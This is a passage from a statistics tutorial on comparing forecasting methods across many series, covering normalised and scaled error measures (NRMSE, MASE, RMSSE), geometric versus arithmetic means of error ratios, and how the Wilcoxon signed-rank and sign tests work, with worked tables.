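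Hamill and Juras recommend checking the scoring procedure with climatological forecasts before using it on a model. With NRMSE, the evaluator can easily do this by scoring a forecast of each series' own historical mean. On stable series without trend or season, the result should be close to 1. If it is much lower, such as 0.32, the score includes differences between the series.

### Choosing a divisor

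The choice of divisor can reverse the order of two methods in the panel average, although it never does so on a single series. The two series with means of 1,000 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 10, again serve as an example.

| | RMSE: model | RMSE: baseline | By mean: model | By mean: baseline | By standard deviation: model | By standard deviation: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
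| Mean 1,000 | 6 | 9 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Mean 20 | 9 | 8 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Average | 7.5 | 8.5 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The baseline has a lower average normalised RMSE than the model if the evaluator divides by the mean, but a higher one if the evaluator divides by the standard deviation. The divisor can also change the result of the signed-rank test, because the test compares the sizes of the differences across series.

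For most panels, the standard deviation of the training data, after removing any clear trend and seasonal pattern, is a sensible default divisor. It doesn't depend on where the scale's zero lies, and the evaluator can set it before seeing any test results. The mean is suitable when errors matter in proportion to the volume of sales and all the means are well above zero. If the data contain recording errors or rare bulk orders, the interquartile range is safer. Another option is to divide by the error of a simple baseline, as Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*.

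Since "NRMSE" can refer to any of these, a report should state the formula, the period that supplied the divisor, and whether the scores were averaged over series or computed from pooled data. Papers often don't even justify their choice of measure. The economist Dennis Ahlburg examined 17 papers on population forecasting for his comment on Armstrong and Collopy's work and found that none did.

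## Dividing by the baseline's error and averaging across series

An evaluator who has computed a baseline forecast can use its error to normalise the model's error, because the two are in the same units and the baseline's error tends to be larger on series that are harder to forecast. Dividing by the baseline's error also compares the two methods directly, unlike dividing by the mean or standard deviation of the series.

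### Relative RMSE and the skill score

The *relative RMSE* on series *i* is the model's RMSE divided by the baseline's RMSE over the same test period:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{model},i}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{baseline},i}}$$

The model is more accurate than the baseline if the ratio is below 1 and less accurate if it is above 1. When the baseline is the last-value forecast, economists call this ratio *Theil's U2*. Henri Theil also proposed a different coefficient, U1, which always lies between 0 and 1, so an author who reports "Theil's U" should state which one.

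In the quarterly sales example, the model with an RMSE of 10 has a relative RMSE of 0.28 against the last value, 0.42 against the historical mean and 2.18 against the seasonal naive forecast. Dividing the model's and the baseline's RMSEs by the mean or standard deviation of the series first would not change these figures, because the divisor cancels.

The *skill score* is one minus the ratio of the errors. Some fields use RMSE for this and others use squared error, which gives two different scores for the same forecasts:

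$$\text{Skill}_{\text{RMSE}} = 1-r \qquad\qquad \text{Skill}_{\text{MSE}} = 1-r^2 = (1-r)(1+r)$$

A relative RMSE of 0.8 corresponds to a skill score of 0.20 on RMSE and 0.36 on squared error. For small gains, the squared-error score is almost twice the RMSE score, so a model that lowers RMSE by 5% can be presented as having a skill of nearly 10%. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is a squared-error skill score with the mean of the test values as its baseline.

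### MASE and RMSSE

Hyndman and Koehler proposed dividing by a naive forecast's error in the training period instead. Their *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE) is

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{h}\displaystyle\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+h}|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{\dfrac{1}{T-m}\displaystyle\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

The numerator is the model's mean absolute error over *h* test periods. The denominator is the average absolute change over one season length *m* in the training data. Hyndman and Koehler used *m* = 1, which compares each value with the one before, while *fev-bench* and many other recent benchmarks use the season length. The *root mean squared scaled error* (RMSSE) does the same with squared errors:

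$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\dfrac{1}{h}\displaystyle\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+h}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}{\dfrac{1}{T-m}\displaystyle\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-m})^2}}$$

The M5 competition ranked its teams by a weighted average of RMSSE, with *m* = 1.

These denominators work well for series with trends. Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) explains that the level of a series can drift while its changes remain stable. In the earlier example of steadily rising sales, the standard deviation nearly doubled when the data grew from 60 to 120 months, but the typical month-to-month change was about 7.1 in both cases.

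The choice of *m* greatly affects the RMSSE on seasonal data. In the shop's two training years, the root mean square of the changes is 39.2 from quarter to quarter and 5.1 from year to year. The model with an RMSE of 10 therefore has an RMSSE of 0.26 with *m* = 1 and 1.96 with *m* = 4.

### Why a score above 1 can still be a win

The naive error in the denominator of MASE comes from an earlier period than the model's error, and usually from a shorter horizon, so a MASE below 1 does not necessarily mean that the model beat a naive forecast over the same period and horizon. Yohou's *Forecast Accuracy*, part of the documentation for a forecasting library, treats a value below 1 as an improvement over naive forecasting, as do many authors.

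On a random walk, the last value is the best possible forecast, and its average squared error grows in proportion to the horizon. For forecasts of the next 12 months from a fixed origin, the average squared error is therefore 6.5 times that of a one-month forecast, because 6.5 is the average of the numbers from 1 to 12. This gives the last value an RMSSE of about √6.5, or 2.5. If a model has an RMSSE of 2.0 over the same test period, its RMSE is 20% lower than the last value's.

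Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, report the MASE of the seasonal naive forecast and 12 other methods. The last column of this table divides each method's average MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast.

| Data | Method | Its MASE | Seasonal naive's MASE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, hourly | Automatic ARIMA | 1.183 | 1.443 | 0.82 |
| Exchange rates, daily | Chronos-2 | 2.390 | 2.405 | 0.99 |
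| Wikipedia page views, monthly | Automatic exponential smoothing | 0.941 | 0.822 | 1.14 |

Automatic ARIMA was clearly more accurate than the seasonal naive forecast on electricity, despite a MASE above 1. On the monthly page views, exponential smoothing had a MASE below 1 but did worse than the seasonal naive forecast. The exchange-rate score of 2.39, though high, was about as good as that of any other method in the study.

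Kourentzes, in slides for a 2016 conference, says MASE is hard to interpret because of the different samples and horizons, and Modern Forecasting goes as far as saying that a MASE of 1.3 doesn't really mean anything. Reporting the baseline's MASE as well makes the score easy enough to interpret. On a single series, dividing the model's MASE by the baseline's cancels the training-period error and leaves the ratio of their test errors.

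The cancellation is incomplete when evaluators average first and divide afterwards. Haugland and colleagues average the scaled errors of all the series in a task, then divide the model's average by the seasonal naive forecast's. A series with a very small training-period error can still dominate both averages.

### Training-period or test-period error

Hyndman and Koehler had good reasons to prefer calculating the baseline's error on the training period. They tested MASE and previously recommended measures on three ordinary series: one from the M3 competition, Disney's monthly stock returns, and sales of a lubricant in large containers. Every measure except MASE was infinite or undefined on at least one series, because the series contained zeros or consecutive equal values.

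They also objected that relative measures need several forecasts per series. If an evaluator has only one forecast for each product, the relative RMSE is the ratio of two single errors. The baseline's error can be close to zero by luck, and the ratio has an infinite variance. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, supports this objection and shows that scaled errors have the statistical properties that standard tests of equal accuracy require, while errors divided by single random-walk errors do not.

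The problem shrinks quickly as the test period grows. If errors are independent and normally distributed, a single baseline error is less than a tenth of its typical size about 8% of the time. An RMSE based on four errors is that small 0.02% of the time. The objection is therefore strong when there is one forecast per series and weak when there are twelve, unless the series has many repeated values.

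Researchers who forecast electricity prices tend to prefer calculating the baseline's error over the test period. Epftoolbox's *rMAE*, a documentation page for software in that field, lists four objections to MASE. Three of them concern what counts as training data. Models trained on different lengths of history would have different denominators, a rolling training window would change the denominator at every forecast origin, and an average of several models may have no single training period. An evaluator can avoid all three problems by computing one denominator per series from a fixed period before the first origin.

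The fourth objection is harder to answer. Electricity prices alternate between calm periods and periods with extreme spikes. Suppose a naive forecast had an average error of €20 in a turbulent training year and €5 in a calm test year. A model with an average error of €8 in the test year would have a MASE of 0.4, although its error was 60% higher than the naive forecast's over the same days. If the calm year came first, a model that beat the naive forecast in the test year could still have a MASE well above 1.

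The developers therefore divide the model's MAE by the MAE of a naive forecast over the test period, which gives a relative MAE. Their example is an average of neural-network forecasts for Nordic prices from the end of 2016 to the end of 2018. Its relative MAE is 0.40 if the baseline copies prices from a week earlier. It is 0.53 with the field's usual baseline, which forecasts Tuesday to Friday by copying the previous day's prices and other days by copying prices from a week earlier.

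Their formula builds the baseline entirely from test values, so it has to skip the first *m* of them. That loss hardly matters with two years of hourly prices, but it would leave nothing of a 12-month test of monthly data. The formula also updates the baseline with each new observation, so it doesn't suit a model that forecasts the whole period from one origin. Computing the baseline's forecasts from the same origin as the model's avoids both problems.

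The baseline's test-period error is the natural denominator for deciding which method did better on a series, because both methods then faced the same conditions. Its training-period error is preferable when each series has very few forecasts or the baseline is often exactly right, as long as the baseline's own score appears next to the model's.

### When the divisor misleads

Intermittent demand is the most common cause of a zero denominator. For example, a spare part might sell in one month out of five, at random. If it has no sales in the last training month or in any of the six test months, the last-value forecast is perfect and the relative RMSE is infinite or undefined. This will happen for 0.8⁷, or 21%, of such products. Modern Forecasting recommends the historical mean as the baseline for this kind of data, since its error is zero only if every test value equals the mean.

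A denominator computed from the training period is rarely zero on these series, but MASE, like MAE, tends to favour forecasts of zero when most periods have no sales. RMSSE uses squared errors, so it favours forecasts of the mean, which are more useful to a company deciding how much stock to hold.

Nearly constant series can distort the average far more. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's electricity data originally had 47 series, including hydroelectric output in a Danish price area that has no hydroelectric plants. The publisher reported this output as zero throughout, so the denominator was almost zero and even a tiny forecast error gave an enormous score. This one series raised the average MASE of two neural models to about a million, so its own score must have been in the tens of millions.

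Moghadasi and Ghaderi's main comparison ranked the 13 methods on each series and averaged the ranks. It reached the same conclusion with and without the Danish series. With 47 series, a single series can change a method's average rank by at most 12/47, or about 0.26. They now exclude any series with fewer than three distinct values in its input. They explain that a threshold relative to the series' own size would have missed the Danish series.

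A level shift at the forecast origin can distort the comparison even when no denominator is close to zero. Suppose sales vary around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 5, and the model forecasts that level. On a typical product, the RMSE is 5 for the model and 7.1 for the last-value forecast. The last-value forecast also has an RMSE of 7.1 over the training period, so the two RMSSEs are 0.71 and 1.00, a difference of 0.29 in the model's favour.

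On another product, sales jump by 100 units just after the origin. Neither method predicts this, but the last observation was 5 units above the old level, so the baseline's RMSE is about 95 and the model's is about 100. Dividing by 7.1 gives a difference of 0.71 in the baseline's favour, which is more than twice the typical difference and entirely due to luck. The relative RMSE on this product is only 1.05, much closer to 1 than the typical 0.71. However, a reader who saw only the relative RMSE would not know that both forecasts were useless.

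### Arithmetic and geometric means

If a model halves the baseline's RMSE on one series and doubles it on another, its relative RMSEs are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the model seems to be 25% worse than the baseline. If the evaluator instead divides the baseline's RMSE by the model's, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their mean is also 1.25, so the baseline now seems to be 25% worse than the model.

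The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. For *N* series it is

$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} r_i\right)^{1/N} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln r_i\right)$$

For 0.5 and 2 it is √(0.5 × 2) = 1, whichever method is in the denominator.

Davydenko and Fildes (2013) show in *Measuring forecasting accuracy* that averaging MASE across a panel of series amounts to taking an arithmetic mean of error ratios, weighted by the number of forecasts for each series. A forecast with half the baseline's error has a ratio of 0.5 and one with twice the baseline's error has a ratio of 2, so the bad forecast moves the average further from 1 than the good one does. They conclude that MASE overrates the baseline.

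This bias always favours the method in the denominator. Multiplying the arithmetic mean of a set of error ratios by the arithmetic mean of their reciprocals never gives less than 1, so both means can be above 1 but they can't both be below it. Each method can therefore appear inferior when the other is the benchmark. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, mistakenly warn of the reverse, that each might appear superior.

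With more than two methods, the choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of the others. In this example the figures are RMSEs.

| | Model A | Model B | Last value | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Product 2 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

Dividing by the error of the last-value forecast gives model A an arithmetic mean of 0.75 and model B a mean of 1.125. Dividing by the error of the seasonal naive forecast swaps these two means. The geometric mean is 0.71 in all four cases, so the models tie with either baseline.

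The geometric mean also makes it easy to change the baseline afterwards. On 111 monthly demographic series from M3, Modern Forecasting found a geometric mean relative RMSE of 0.643 for complex exponential smoothing and 0.884 for automatic exponential smoothing, both relative to the last value. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.727, the same as comparing the two methods directly. With arithmetic means, the evaluator would have to go back to the individual series.

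Davydenko and Fildes developed their argument using data from a European maker of household and personal-care products. Its experts had adjusted 69% of the 6,882 monthly software forecasts for 412 products. The adjustments raised the average percentage error from 48% to 57%, but they reduced the error by 10% when it was measured by the geometric mean of MAE ratios. MASE fell by about 6%, from 0.96 to 0.90. For upward adjustments alone, MASE did not change, while the geometric mean improved by 4%.

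The gap between MASE and the geometric mean is modest, and the type of average may not explain all of it. MASE divided the errors by those of a naive forecast, while the geometric mean compared the adjusted forecasts directly with the software's. The much larger gap between these two measures and percentage errors arose mainly because some products had very low sales in some months.

### When one series dominates the geometric mean

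A geometric mean is less sensitive than an arithmetic mean to very large ratios but more sensitive to ratios close to zero. Suppose a model has 20% more error than the baseline on nine series, and its forecast for a tenth is almost perfect, with a relative RMSE of 0.001. The arithmetic mean is 1.08, while the geometric mean is 0.59, which suggests a 41% reduction in error. If the last ratio were exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero too, however badly the model did on the other nine.

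*fev-bench* limits the influence of such cases by replacing ratios below 0.01 with 0.01 and ratios above 100 with 100. In this example, the geometric mean would still be 0.74. Davydenko and Fildes suggest leaving out the highest and lowest 5% of the log ratios, which changed their result only from 0.90 to 0.89. But they round the number of series to remove down, so the rule removes nothing from a panel of ten series, or from any panel with fewer than 20.

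Modern Forecasting suggests investigating series with a ratio of zero or infinity and probably removing them. This is reasonable for a pre-ordered product whose sales everyone knew in advance. It is risky as a general policy, because an evaluator who removes series after seeing the results may discard one method's best forecasts. A rule based on the training data, such as Moghadasi and Ghaderi's minimum of three distinct values, avoids this problem. Reporting the median ratio is also a useful check. In the ten-series example it is 1.2, which shows that the model usually lost.

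Very short test periods cause a less obvious bias. Davydenko and Fildes compare two methods whose errors have the same variance, so their true relative RMSE is 1. One method has mostly small errors and a few very large ones, while the other has normally distributed errors. If the evaluator takes the geometric mean of the ratios of single errors, the first method appears 31% better. In their experiments, which used MAE, the bias became negligible once each series had more than about four or five errors. RMSE depends more on rare large errors, so it may need a longer test.

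The geometric mean measures the factor by which a model typically changes the error on a series, not the total cost of the errors. Halving the error on a product that sells 10 units a month doesn't make up for doubling it on one that sells 10,000, but the two changes cancel out in the geometric mean. A company that wants to know how much a model would save should weight the errors by their cost and add them up.

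### The log ratio as a paired difference

Taking logarithms turns the ratio of two errors into a difference:

$$d_i = \ln\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{baseline},i}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{model},i}} = \ln \text{RMSE}_{\text{baseline},i} - \ln \text{RMSE}_{\text{model},i}$$

This *log ratio* is positive when the model is better. It is 0.69 when the model halves the baseline's error and −0.69 when the model doubles it. Small values approximate the proportional reduction in error, so 0.05 means the model's error is about 5% lower. The average of the log ratios is −ln *G*, so a test on them and a geometric mean relative RMSE describe the same quantity.

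The log ratio also removes the need to choose a divisor. In the earlier example, two series had means of 1,000 and 20, and both had a standard deviation of 10. The model's RMSEs were 6 and 9, and the baseline's were 9 and 8.

| | Difference in NRMSE, by mean | Difference in NRMSE, by standard deviation | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Mean 20 | −0.050 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

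In every column, the model beats the baseline on the first series and loses to it on the second. Dividing by the mean makes the loss larger than the win, while dividing by the standard deviation makes it smaller. The log ratio is the same with any divisor or none. Using it still involves a judgement, because it treats a reduction in RMSE from 2 to 1 as equal to one from 200 to 100, even if the two products sell equally well.

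Davydenko and Fildes recommend applying the signed-rank test to log ratios if the ratios are distributed roughly symmetrically. On their company data, the improvement from upward adjustments was significant at the 5% level, although MASE had shown no change. They multiply each log ratio by the number of forecasts for that product before testing, so a product with 40 forecasts and a log ratio of 0.1 counts as a larger difference than one with 10 forecasts and a log ratio of 0.3. When every series has the same number of test periods, this multiplication does not affect the test result.

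If only one RMSE is zero, the log ratio is infinite and the average is meaningless. The signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, so the evaluator can still include the series as the largest difference in the panel. If both RMSEs are zero, the two methods have tied on that series.

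## How the Wilcoxon signed-rank test works

If a model beats the baseline on eight of ten series, the evidence in its favour is stronger when the two losses are narrow than when they are the largest differences. The signed-rank test accounts for this by ranking the differences by size. The chemist Frank Wilcoxon proposed it in *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* (1945). According to *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026), a critique of the test's use in search engine research, he mainly wanted to reduce calculation before computers were available.

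The test uses one paired difference per series. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, stresses that the sample size is the number of data sets, however many observations each contains. Ten products with 12 test months each therefore give ten differences, not 120. If the evaluator used a rolling origin, they should combine the errors from all origins into one RMSE per series before taking the differences.

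### From differences to rank sums

The table shows ten products, with RMSE divided by average monthly sales to give NRMSE. The paired difference is the baseline's NRMSE minus the model's, so it is positive when the model is better.

| Product | Divisor | Baseline NRMSE | Model NRMSE | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 8 |
| B | 20 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 6 |
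| C | 15 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9 |
| D | 40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 4 |
| E | 25 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 5 |
| F | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 | 1 |
| G | 30 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 7 |
| H | 800 | 0.28 | 0.31 | −0.03 | 2 |
| I | 12 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 10 |
| J | 60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 3 |

To get the ranks, the evaluator ignores the signs and numbers the differences from the smallest to the largest. The next step is to add up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately:

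$$W^{+}=\sum_{d_i>0} r_i \qquad\qquad W^{-}=\sum_{d_i<0} r_i$$

Here *dᵢ* is the difference on series *i* and *rᵢ* is its rank. The model lost on products F and H, which have ranks 1 and 2, so *W*⁻ = 3. The other eight ranks add up to *W*⁺ = 52. The two sums always total *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which is 55 for ten series, so either one is enough for the test.

Programs report different statistics for the same test, but the p-value is the same. Some give *W*⁺, some give the smaller of the two sums, and SAS reports *W*⁺ minus *n*(*n* + 1)/4, which gives 24.5 here.

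### The exact p-value

Under the null hypothesis, a difference of any given size is as likely to be negative as positive. This requires the differences to be symmetric around zero, an assumption that forecast errors do not always meet. If this assumption holds and the series are independent, all 2ⁿ possible patterns of signs across *n* series are equally likely.

Lecture notes from McGill University list all 16 patterns of wins and losses possible with four series. A rank sum of 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 or 10 can arise in only one way, and each sum from 3 to 7 in two ways. For example, *W*⁻ is 3 if the model loses only on the series with rank 3, or only on those with ranks 1 and 2.

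Ten products allow 1,024 patterns of wins and losses. In five of them, *W*⁻ is 3 or less: no losses, one loss with rank 1, 2 or 3, or two losses with ranks 1 and 2. Another five patterns favour the baseline just as strongly. The two-sided p-value is therefore 10/1,024, or 0.0098, so the model's advantage is significant at the 5% level.

A computer doesn't have to list every pattern. Let *c*ₙ(*w*) be the number of patterns of *n* signs in which the negative ranks add up to *w*. Either the largest rank, *n*, is positive and the others must supply the whole sum, or it is negative and they must supply *w* − *n*. This gives

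$$c_n(w)=c_{n-1}(w)+c_{n-1}(w-n)$$

so a program can build up the counts one series at a time.

With only five series, the test cannot give a significant result at the 5% level, even if one method wins on every series. There are 32 possible patterns of wins and losses, and in two of them, one for each method, the same method wins every time. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625. With six series it is 2/64 = 0.031.

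A one-sided test counts only the patterns that favour the model, which halves these p-values, so five wins out of five give p = 0.031. It is legitimate only if the evaluator chose it before seeing the results and would treat a clear win for the baseline the same as a tie.

### The normal approximation

For larger panels, many programs replace the exact count with a normal distribution. Under the null hypothesis, the rank *i* is in *W*⁻ with probability 1/2, so it contributes *i*/2 to the mean and *i*²/4 to the variance. Adding up the contributions from 1 to *n* gives

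$$\text{mean}=\frac{n(n+1)}{4} \qquad\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{24}$$

and the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{W^{-}-\text{mean}}{\sqrt{\text{variance}}}$$

For the ten products, the mean is 27.5 and the variance is 96.25, so *z* = (3 − 27.5)/9.81 = −2.50. This gives a two-sided p-value of 0.013, compared with an exact value of 0.0098.

*Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing machine-learning models, accepts the normal approximation for more than about ten pairs. With fewer pairs, the approximation can mislead. If a model wins on all five series of a panel, *z* is −2.02 and the approximate p-value is 0.043, which looks significant at the 5% level, but the exact p-value is 0.0625.

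Some programs switch from exact p-values to an approximation at smaller sample sizes than others. SAS's *Modifications of the Wilcoxon signed rank test and exact p-values* (2023) says that its standard procedure computes exact values only for up to 20 non-zero differences, while the StatsDirect help page *Wilcoxon's Signed Ranks Test* gives a limit of 200. Evaluators with a few dozen series can therefore usually get an exact value if they choose software with a high enough limit.

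### Ties and zeros

Wilcoxon assumed that no two differences would be the same size and that none would be zero. Real results break both assumptions, especially after rounding.

If two differences have the same size, each gets the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. Two differences that tie for ranks 3 and 4 both get 3.5. Ties change the possible rank sums, so the standard tables are no longer exact. Teaching notes from the University of Minnesota describe using the standard distribution with ties as wrong, but not horribly wrong. In their example of 12 differences that include ties, the one-sided p-value is 0.0386 from the standard distribution and 0.0335 from all 4,096 sign patterns of the tied ranks.

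Demšar advises against rounding the differences to one or two decimals, because the resulting ties make the test less likely to detect a real advantage. Without any rounding, however, a program may give equal differences separate ranks, because computers store most decimals inexactly and 0.5 − 0.4 comes out slightly different from 0.4 − 0.3. Rounding to about ten decimals prevents this without creating false ties.

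Zeros are a more serious problem. They arise in forecasting when a model reproduces the baseline exactly, as automatic ARIMA does when it selects a random walk and the baseline is the last value. There are three common ways to treat them:

- Drop the zeros and rank the rest, as Wilcoxon later recommended. *Time Series Forecasting based on Solana Digital Asset Dataset* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency data, does this.
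- Rank the zeros with the other differences, then leave their ranks out of both sums. John Pratt proposed this in 1959, and the statistics program JMP uses his method.
- Rank the zeros and divide their ranks equally between *W*⁺ and *W*⁻, as Demšar does.

Pratt found that dropping zeros can give absurd results. Suppose the differences on 13 series are 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18. Without the zero, *W*⁻ is 12 and the two-sided p-value is 0.034. If the model does slightly worse on every series, so that each difference falls by 0.5, the zero becomes a loss with rank 1, *W*⁻ rises to 14, and the p-value falls to 0.027. The evidence for the model appears stronger even though the model got worse. With Pratt's method, the p-value rises from 0.024 to 0.027, as it should.

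The choice often hardly matters. SAS gives a medical example with ten patients, two of whom had a difference of zero. *W*⁺ is 34 if the zeros are dropped and 48 with Pratt's method, but the p-value is 0.0234 both times. The choice matters far more when most of the differences are zero. The next table compares two cases. In Demšar's example, one version of a decision-tree program beat another on ten data sets, lost on two and tied on two. In an imaginary panel of 100 series, the model wins on ten and ties on the other 90.

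| Treatment of zeros | 10 wins, 2 losses, 2 ties | 10 wins, 90 ties |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | p = 0.007 | p = 0.002 |
| Pratt's method | p = 0.008 | p = 0.002 |
| Divide their ranks (normal approximation) | p = 0.011 | p = 0.10 |

On the imaginary panel, the first two treatments provide strong evidence that the model is better where it differs from the baseline. But it differs on only a tenth of the series, which p = 0.002 does not show. The Minnesota notes accept dropping zeros in this test, but add that ignoring data in favour of the null hypothesis "still seems like cheating". An evaluator should at least report the number of zeros and how the software treated them.

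### The sign test

The *sign test* uses only the number of wins and ignores the size of the differences. It is the coin-tossing calculation used earlier to introduce p-values. Flores (1986) introduced it to forecasting in *Use of the sign test to supplement the percentage better statistic*, to supplement Percent Better, the share of series on which a method wins.

For the ten products, eight or more wins for either method occur in 112 of the 1,024 patterns, so the sign test's p-value is 0.11. The signed-rank test gave a smaller p-value, 0.0098, because the two losses were the two smallest differences. *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, a chapter of the Handbook of Biological Statistics, has a less extreme example, which compares the aluminium content of wood from 13 poplar varieties in August and November. Ten differences went one way and three the other. The sign test gave a p-value of 0.092,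 and the signed-rank test gave 0.040.

The sign test therefore needs a more one-sided result to reach significance. This table gives the requirements for a two-sided p-value below 0.05, assuming no ties or zeros.

| Series | Signed-rank test: smaller rank sum at most | Sign test: wins at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 14 | 21 | 12 |
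| 20 | 52 | 15 |

Demšar's widely used table of critical values for the sign test is more lenient than the exact calculation. It lists five wins out of five as significant at the 0.05 level, although the exact p-value is 0.0625, and 11 out of 14, although the exact p-value is 0.057. In his decision-tree example, Demšar reaches 11 wins out of 14 by counting one of the two ties as a win, and calls the result significant. The exact p-value is slightly too high for that, but dropping both ties leaves ten wins out of 12 and a p-value of 0.039.

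### How the divisor changes the result

If the evaluator of the ten products had skipped normalisation and tested the raw RMSEs, each difference would be the normalised difference multiplied by that product's divisor. The table also includes the log ratio from the previous section.

| Product | Difference in NRMSE | Rank | Difference in RMSE | Rank | Log ratio | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
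| A | 0.12 | 8 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.274 | 9 |
| B | 0.09 | 6 | 1.80 | 3 | 0.241 | 7 |
| C | 0.14 | 9 | 2.10 | 6 | 0.261 | 8 |
| D | 0.05 | 4 | 2.00 | 5 | 0.154 | 5 |
| E | 0.07 | 5 | 1.75 | 2 | 0.136 | 4 |
| F | −0.02 | 1 | −20.00 | 9 | −0.065 | 1 |
| G | 0.10 | 7 | 3.00 | 8 | 0.239 | 6 |
| H | −0.03 | 2 | −24.00 | 10 | −0.102 | 2 |
| I | 0.16 | 10 | 1.92 | 4 | 0.278 | 10 |
| J | 0.04 | 3 | 2.40 | 7 | 0.105 | 3 |
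| ***W*⁻** | | **3** | | **19** | | **3** |
| **p-value** | | **0.0098** | | **0.43** | | **0.0098** |

The model wins on the same eight products in every column, so the sign test always gives a p-value of 0.11. But F and H sell far more than the other products, so in raw units the model's narrow losses on them become the two largest differences. This raises *W*⁻ from 3 to 19, and a clearly significant result becomes one that would arise by chance more than four times in ten.

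Multiplying all the differences by the same number does not change their ranks. Dividing every RMSE in the panel by the same constant therefore leaves the p-value at 0.43. The test result can change only if the divisor varies from series to series.

The range of possible *W*⁻ values depends on the number of losses. With two losses in ten series, *W*⁻ can range from 1 + 2 = 3 to 9 + 10 = 19, so this example covers the whole range.

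| Wins out of 10 | Sign test | Lowest signed-rank p-value | Highest signed-rank p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

A model that wins on seven series could thus appear significantly better than the baseline or exactly equal to it, depending on how the differences are scaled. Sensible divisors will rarely produce both extremes on the same panel, but an evaluator who tried several and reported the most favourable could easily turn an unclear result into a significant one. Evaluators should therefore choose the divisor before running the test.

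The signed-rank test assumes that differences on different data sets are comparable, "but only qualitatively", as Demšar puts it. The evaluator has to believe that a difference of 0.12 on product A matters more than one of 0.04 on product J, but not that it matters exactly three times as much. In raw RMSE, this would mean that an extra error of 20 units on a product that sells 1,000 a month is worse than an extra error of 3 units on one that sells 30. A warehouse manager might agree, but someone asking which method generally forecasts better probably wouldn't.

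Even the warehouse manager should not treat the test on raw RMSE as a measure of total error. If the model had lost to the baseline by 4 units on product F instead of 20, the difference would still have had rank 9 and the p-value would still have been 0.43. The baseline has slightly lower total error, with RMSEs that add up to 620 units against the model's 648.

Transforming the errors can also change the ranks. Taking logarithms reorders several of the wins in the table, although *W*⁻ stays the same here. An R manual page on RDocumentation describes an alternative by Kornbrot called the *rank difference test*. It ranks all the errors of both methods together and then uses the differences between those ranks, so taking the logarithm of every error has no effect. It is also much less sensitive to scale on the ten products, with p-values of 0.016 for NRMSE and 0.023 for raw RMSE. But dividing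 each series by a different number can still reorder the pooled errors, so the analyst still has to choose a divisor.

### The rank-sum test and ranks within a series

Wilcoxon's 1945 paper covered both paired measurements and two separate groups. For separate groups he proposed the *rank-sum test*, also known as the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the values together and compares each group's rank sum. People often confuse the two tests because both are named after him. Hewamalage and colleagues, for example, name the rank-sum test as a way to compare two forecasts.

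When both methods forecast the same series, the errors are paired, and the rank-sum test ignores the pairing. On the ten products, the rank-sum test gives a p-value of about 0.25 for the NRMSEs, compared with 0.0098 from the signed-rank test. Some products are much harder to forecast than others, and these differences hide the model's consistent but modest advantage. The signed-rank test avoids this by subtracting one error from the other on each product before ranking.

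The rank-sum test is appropriate when the two groups contain different series. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used the signed-rank test to compare each forecasting model with the best one on the same series. They also examined whether Google's TimesFM models had a special advantage on Wikipedia page views, which made up much of those models' training data. The TimesFM models ranked an average of 0.53 places ahead of Amazon's Chronos models on 1,500 Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places ahead on 754 other series. The Wikipedia series could not be naturally paired with the others, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the two groups with the rank-sum test, which gave a p-value below 0.00001.

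Hewamalage and colleagues also say that the errors need not be on a common scale, because the test ranks the methods on each series separately. That is true of the sign test and of the *Friedman test*, which ranks all the methods within each series and compares their average ranks. Dividing every method's RMSE on a series by the same number does not change the order of the methods, so these tests give the same result for raw RMSE and NRMSE.

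The signed-rank test ranks differences across series, and the rank-sum test pools the errors from all the series, so the advice applies to neither. An evaluator who followed it and applied the signed-rank test to the raw RMSEs of the ten products would get a p-value of 0.43 instead of 0.0098, and might conclude that there was no evidence for the model in the panel.

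## When the signed-rank test is appropriate for forecast errors

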